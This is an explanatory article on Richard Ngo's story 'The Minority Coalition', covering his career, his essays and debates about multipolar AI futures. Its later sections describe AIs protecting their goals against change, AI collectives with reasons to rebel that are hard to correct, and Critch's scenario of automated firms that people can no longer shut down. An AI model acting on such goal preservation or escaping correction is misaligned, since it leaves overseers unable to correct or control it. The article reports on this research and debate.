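# "The Minority Coalition", a short story by Richard Ngo

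## Who wrote "The Minority Coalition", and where does it belong in his fiction?

"The Minority Coalition" is a short story by Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has been writing fiction about possible futures since mid-2023. The story takes about five minutes to read. Ngo publishes his fiction on Narrative Ark, his free newsletter and website. On 24 June 2024 he posted a link to this story on LessWrong, an internet forum whose members discuss AI risk, philosophy and how to reason well.

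### Ngo's career

Ngo spent his childhood between New Zealand and Vietnam and began reading about AI on LessWrong and other sites in high school. In an interview with Steve Hsu, a physicist who hosts the podcast *Manifold*, he described the years since as a back-and-forth between philosophy and machine learning. He took a degree in computer science and philosophy at Oxford and a master's in machine learning at Cambridge, then joined the AI company DeepMind in London as a research engineer. There he worked with the researcher Jan Leike on early versions of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people judge what a system does and the system learns to do more of what they prefer. The systems were mostly simulated robots that hopped or tried to find their way through a maze. Very few people at DeepMind were working on language at the time. The company's leaders thought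 intelligence needed a body and a world to act in, and Ngo recalled that this belief was strongest on the multi-agent team, which studied how many artificial agents interacted in a shared environment.

Ngo left DeepMind around 2020 without another job lined up and spent a year on a doctorate in the philosophy of machine learning, which he said was hardly a field. At DeepMind, he had been bothered by the questions of what people mean by artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI that can do the whole range of human intellectual work), and what the arguments that AI threatens human existence rest on. He had found everyone there more confused about both than he expected. He was still at Cambridge when OpenAI offered him a job. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted an in-house futurist and had contacted him on Facebook. Ngo worked on OpenAI's governance team from 2021 to 2024, forecasting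 what advanced AI would be able to do and what risks it would bring. He met Altman regularly and had, he told Hsu, a lot of intellectual freedom. "The Minority Coalition" came out in the year he left.

He now views that job much more negatively. When the alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board, Ngo responded that fear of getting on the wrong side of OpenAI's executives had driven many of his actions there, and that he had often made excuses for conduct that contradicted the company's stated goal. He also gave up his membership of Constellation, an office shared by several AI safety organisations, because he thought Christiano's approach had too much influence on its strategy. He wrote this long after the story, so it is weak evidence of what he was thinking in June 2024.

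Ngo is now independent. His recent work includes draft curricula on politics and on what it is to be an intelligent agent. He wrote in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that an organisation called Resolution offered him a research post, then withdrew it out of concern that his publicly stated political views would make other researchers harder to hire.

### Why he writes fiction, and what kinds

In the introduction to *Stories*, the LessWrong sequence that collects his fiction, Ngo explained that he writes stories because fiction "forces concreteness", both about the future and about how people or AIs experience it. For example, an essayist can claim that AI will transform work without giving details, but a story writer has to decide who the characters are, what they do all day and whether they mind.

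Ngo sorts his fiction into three categories and recommends a starting point for each. His traditional short stories deal mostly with the human side of the future, and he suggests beginning with "The Witness", about a man who wakes up in the future again and again. His vignettes and fables explore an idea more directly. For these he recommends "The Ants and the Grasshopper", whose title recalls Aesop's fable about a grasshopper that sings all summer and has nothing to eat in winter.

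His third category is "AI autofiction", stories that show how the world might look to a future AI. Literary critics use "autofiction" for novels based on the writer's own life. Ngo warns that these AI stories usually assume more technical knowledge. The one to begin with is "Succession".

It is unclear where "The Minority Coalition" falls among the three. LessWrong lists the story under its title and author, with no category. Its absence from the sequence means little. The sequence also leaves out "CIV: a story", which Ngo posted to the forum nine days before "The Minority Coalition", and "Succession", which he recommends in the sequence's introduction, so inclusion evidently did not depend on whether he thought a story worth reading.

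### Publication

The LessWrong post went up at 20:01 UTC as a link to the story on Narrative Ark. It received nine comments and 103 points from readers' votes, which put it about thirtieth among the forum's posts for June 2024. The top post that month had 459 points. "CIV", which is nearly twice as long, received 98 points and six comments. This is a respectable response for fiction on a forum made up mostly of essays and technical reports, though small in absolute terms.

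*Narrative Ark* is a small newsletter. Reletter, a newsletter directory, lists 26 issues under the tagline "Stories of the future". A few of them are not stories about AI. One consists of poems built on the phrase "epistemic status", the note that LessWrong authors often put at the top of a post to say how sure they are of it. Another piece, "From the Archives", opens with lines from the *Epic of Gilgamesh*.

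Two stories that followed "The Minority Coalition" show some of Ngo's range. "Trojan Sky" begins with a child who has to recite safety rules every morning: don't talk to jabberjays, keep your eyes away from screensnakes. "The Gentle Romance", which Asimov Press published, follows someone living through a transition to utopia, and Ngo called it the story he had put the most time and effort into. After "Trojan Sky" he released no fiction for eight months, and then he announced a book.

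### *The Gentle Romance*

Ngo's first collection of fiction, *The Gentle Romance: Stories of AI and Humanity*, takes its title from that story. Encour Press published it on 12 December 2025, with twenty-two stories in 224 pages. The publisher's description mentions lovers who merge their minds, personalities that split across millions of copies, and AI powers that dictate new political systems. The publisher highlights three stories, "The Witness", "Lentando" and the title story. In "Lentando" a consultant pieces together a secret from her own deleted selves, and in the title story a lonely man finds a deep connection through a device that links to his brain.

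"The Minority Coalition" is not among those three, but there is some reason to think it is one of the other nineteen stories in the book. Narrative Ark has 26 issues, and at least two of them (the poems and the book announcement) are not stories, so a collection of twenty-two would have to include most of the rest unless Ngo wrote many new ones for it. This is a guess, and it does not settle whether he revised the text for the book.

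Most of the recorded praise for the book comes from people the publisher quotes to sell it. John Schulman, whom the publisher calls the creator of ChatGPT, found the stories "engaging and grounded in real ideas about the future". Hannu Rajaniemi, author of the novel *The Quantum Thief*, argued that contact with real AI systems has made countless science-fiction conventions about AI obsolete, and that new stories need a writer who has worked directly with the most advanced models. Ngo's career fits that description. These endorsements are for the whole collection, so they don't show how good any one story is. On NetGalley, a site that gives reviewers early copies, only three members had rated the book.

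### Coalitions, multipolar scenarios and power concentration

The word "coalition" in the story's title often comes up in discussions of politics among AIs. It means a group of agents with different goals who act together because none can get its way alone. According to Tufts University's page on the word, a coalition is generally temporary, and its members' differences persist while it lasts.

Suppose ten households share a building, and any spending needs six votes. Four households want a bicycle shed, three want a garden and three want to save the money, so no group has six votes. If the shed and garden households back a plan that includes both, they have seven votes, even though the shed households still don't care about the garden. Each group is also a faction, meaning a group inside a larger body that pursues its own goals against rivals.

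In parliamentary politics, a "minority coalition" is a group of parties that govern together with fewer than half the seats and so need outside support to pass a law. The title could equally refer to an alliance of several minorities, like the one in the building.

Coalitions also depend on members being able to tell who is keeping to the terms. Ngo made this point about his own field when discussing what safety-minded employees of AI companies should do. He compared resigning with staying on the payroll while refusing to work and agitating from inside. Everyone can see a resignation, and everyone knows that everyone else has seen it. The other plan has many parts that outsiders can't check and that are easy to rationalise, so it's hard to tell who is a coalition member in good standing.

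A multipolar scenario is a future in which several powerful AIs, or groups that control them, coexist and none dominates. In another exchange, Ngo distinguished a theory of one agent whose computing power keeps growing from one of several agents whose power grows together. In the second case, the agents' relative strength may not change much, and the dynamics between them could persist however capable each becomes. He said those dynamics were what interested him.

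Power concentration happens when one person, group or AI system gains decisive control over society. A multipolar scenario can end that way if one party gets far enough ahead of the others. Weaker parties may form a coalition to stop a stronger one, but a coalition that wins can also make its victory permanent, as the seven households would if they voted to bar the other three from future meetings.

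## What happens in the story, and how is it told?

I could not open the text of "The Minority Coalition", so I cannot retell the plot, describe the narration or say who belongs to the coalition in the title.

A character named Kurzweil apparently argues that the singularity is coming, though this detail comes second-hand. The name presumably refers to Ray Kurzweil, a futurist who was a director of engineering at Google when Fortune (2017) interviewed him. The magazine described the singularity as the point when computers surpass human intelligence. Kurzweil welcomed this and thought AI would do far more good than harm in the long run. It isn't clear from this detail whether the character is a human or an AI, or whether the prediction comes true in the story.

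### How Ngo used the word "coalition" a month later

On 22 July 2024, four weeks after he posted the story, Ngo published an essay called "Coalitional agency". Its opening, which appears in ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of richard ngo*, shows that he was then thinking about coalitions of various goals within a single mind. The opening doesn't mention the story, so it is weak evidence of what the story's title means.

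In an earlier essay in the same series, Ngo argued that as AIs become more intelligent, their goals will become more systematic, until they converge on "squiggle-maximization", forum shorthand for filling the world with copies of some simple pattern that people would find worthless. He also considered how AIs themselves might prevent this by protecting their existing goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that agents with very different goals would all have reason to protect their goals, since an agent whose goals change will probably stop pursuing the old ones.

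An agent that learns more about the world may find that its old goals no longer make sense. Ngo's example is a medieval believer who wants above all to get their soul into heaven, then becomes smarter and realises there are no souls or heaven. The believer could drop the goal or adapt it, perhaps into avoiding torture while alive. If the goal were completely fixed, they would have to keep basing their decisions on increasingly convoluted hypotheticals in which God existed.

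Ngo modeled this trade-off between keeping goals and systematizing them by treating each goal as a smaller agent that understands its situation and looks after its own interests. The whole agent also wants to systematize its goals, and this aim has to bargain with the others. Outside incentives affect each goal's bargaining position and how easily the goals can make binding agreements, but they don't dominate.

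The outcome then depends heavily on where the agent starts. A fairly stupid subagent can keep significant influence after the others become highly intelligent if it locked that influence in early. Ngo compared this to the way his childhood goals still affect what he does. He called the idea "fairly nascent" and said its first assumption was especially speculative, because researchers were still debating whether whole AIs understand their own situation, let alone whether the goals inside them do.

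## What does the story suggest about AI factions and power, and how did readers take it?

Readers seem to have liked the story, which has 103 points on LessWrong, but the score doesn't show how they interpreted it. No known reader has linked it to multipolar scenarios or power concentration. Ngo has written about both subjects outside his fiction. We can learn his views on groups of AIs and people from that writing, but not what he meant by this story.

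At least one reader of the collection was "surprised and delighted" by how closely Ngo's work matched expectations they had struggled to put into words. According to *The Gentle Romance Book Review*, the book gathers stories Ngo had already published online, with some improved editing and a couple of new pieces. This makes it more likely that "The Minority Coalition" is included, since he had published fairly few stories and about twenty of the book's twenty-two must come from them. If it is, the wording may differ from the 2024 version.

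### Many AIs as one system

In his 2020 essay "AGIs as collectives", Ngo argued that we may end up dealing with a large group of AIs instead of a single mind. A company that trained one very capable AI would have strong reasons to copy it many times and let the copies share what they learned. He called such a group, considered as one system, a collective AGI. He compared this to humans and chimpanzees. No single human was clever enough to take over the world from the chimpanzees, but millions of humans building on each other's knowledge were.

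Ngo distinguished a collective AGI from a single AI made of modules that a developer trains together for one objective, and from a network of specialised AI services, each built for its own task. The members of a collective AGI are generally intelligent, may start out identical, and can each have ambitious goals of their own. They cooperate because it suits them individually. Factions are therefore much easier to imagine in a collective AGI, whose members might have reasons to rebel that a translation service, for example, would not.

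According to the essay, this could help with safety because the members would have to pass information to each other in some shared language, which people might be able to read. But a collective could also be harder to correct. If a thousand AIs work on a project for a year and it goes badly, it's difficult to work out which of them made the mistakes and should be trained to act differently.

In more recent shortform posts, Ngo made the broader claim that the principles of agency are "scale-free", which roughly means that the same principles apply to the parts of a mind, a person, a company and a country. If so, what economists, sociologists and political scientists have learned about groups of people can help researchers align AIs, and research on AIs can help explain groups of people.

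In his 2026 comments, Ngo said he prefers theories of several agents growing more powerful together to theories of one. He called the single-agent approach badly motivated because other agents are the most interesting part of most environments. He suggested a test involving logical inductors, mathematical models of a reasoner that keeps improving its probabilities for statements it can't yet prove. The person he was replying to had claimed that a malevolent superintelligence couldn't predictably mislead such a reasoner in the long run. Ngo asked whether this would still be true if the superintelligence kept getting smarter too. Similarly, a chess player who studies forever may eventually beat any opponent who has stopped studying, but might not beat one who keeps studying just as hard.

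He also rejected the idea that only humans face limits on thinking. A superintelligence would have far more computing power than we do, but still a finite amount. He expects a single elegant theory to cover limited agents of many sizes and to explain some behaviour that now looks peculiarly human. This is more a research bet than a result, and Ngo noted that he was fairly new to the field and told readers not to defer much to his intuitions.

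### Would competition among AIs end in disaster?

If several AIs become more powerful together, the rivalry between them may never go away. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, argued in "What Multipolar Failure Looks Like" (2021) that such rivalry could kill everyone without any single AI going rogue. In his main example, companies buy software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. It works so well that it soon replaces the managers, and companies that keep humans in charge lose business. The automated companies trade more and more with each other. People can't tell whether this still benefits them, and by the time they are sure it doesn't, they depend on the companies too heavily to shut them down. The companies keep using up resources that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

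Replacing one company or one AI wouldn't help, because competition would push the replacement to behave the same way. Suppose ten companies each spend 5% of their revenue on people who check their AI's decisions. A company that stops checking can cut its prices and take customers from the other nine. Soon the others have to stop too, even if all ten would prefer that everyone keep checking.

One reply to Critch was that reasonably aligned AIs would coordinate much as humans do, because an AI that does what its owners want has the same reasons to avoid disaster as they do. Shareholders don't want to suffocate, so the ten companies' AIs could negotiate a rule that every company must keep its checkers.

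Even if the reply is right, humans have a mixed record of cooperating. In 1987, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and they largely succeeded. They have done much worse with greenhouse gases, which are far more expensive to give up. AIs might be better than people at negotiating and at catching cheats. They might also make competition so fast that a company loses its market before anyone has drafted an agreement.

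People sometimes join a race because they expect it to happen anyway. Ngo thinks much of the reasoning behind *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 memo by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner about the race to build superintelligence, was that a race was coming regardless, so it might as well be one with slightly more attention to safety. Ngo, who knows Aschenbrenner personally, said that if this was the reasoning, it was bad and self-deceptive. The fourth or fifth company in the example above reasons similarly when it drops its checkers because it expects the others to drop theirs.

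### When one side gets too strong

The reply to Critch works best if many people have AIs of similar strength. If one party's AIs are far stronger than everyone else's, their obedience could make matters worse. This is a central concern of *Liberty by Design*, a book about how AI could lead to an "unrecoverable concentration of power". It argues that an executive branch equipped with superintelligence would be too strong to control if the country improved its laws but left oversight and enforcement as they were. At present, a president who wants to break the law needs the help of many officials and soldiers, some of whom may refuse, but a president with enough obedient AIs would no longer need them. The book proposes using AI in governing and oversight as well.

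Power can also concentrate because the people who might have resisted give way. In his 2025 talk "Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking", Ngo argued that people working on AI safety need to understand politics as well as technology. In much harsher comments in 2026, he wrote that AGI companies had captured the AI safety movement over the previous decade, and that the movement couldn't reliably improve the world until it became much better at dealing with adversaries.

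Ngo's main example was the OpenAI board's failed attempt to fire Sam Altman. He said several senior safety researchers feared losing their influence and pushed hard to bring Altman back. Many others kept quiet about the company's misconduct because they feared agreements that barred them from criticising it. Staying close to power can seem sensible to each person, since an insider may be able to do some good later, but if everyone reasons this way, nobody uses the influence they are protecting.

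Ngo blames much of this on conflict-aversion, which he thinks reduces conflict now but causes more of it later. He compares it to someone forgetting to do something they promised their partner and not mentioning it. They avoid an awkward conversation that evening but have a worse one when the partner finds out.

This is one participant's account, and he openly disagrees with some of the people he describes. They could reasonably answer that safety work inside the companies has value and that mass resignations would leave the most powerful AI in the hands of people who care less. One commenter told Ngo that it's hard to reason about what would have happened otherwise, but they saw no great alternative. Ngo replied that it was their job to find one or stop contributing.

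### Placing the story in this debate

Where "The Minority Coalition" fits depends partly on where each party gets its power. If the parties are about equally strong, the story shares an assumption with the reply to Critch. If one is far ahead, it is closer to *Liberty by Design*. It also matters whether the coalition's members keep their word because they can check up on each other, as Ngo thinks human allies must, or just because they fear what happens if the coalition breaks up. The ending could leave several parties able to block one another, or leave the winners answerable to nobody.

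Ngo chose how the story ends. A story can show how one event might lead to another, and readers can object to any step they find implausible, but it can't show how likely the whole sequence is or whether a small change early on would have changed the outcome. *Liberty by Design* also uses a short story to make its case about power, with the caveat that the future will almost surely go differently, along "one of a million possible paths".
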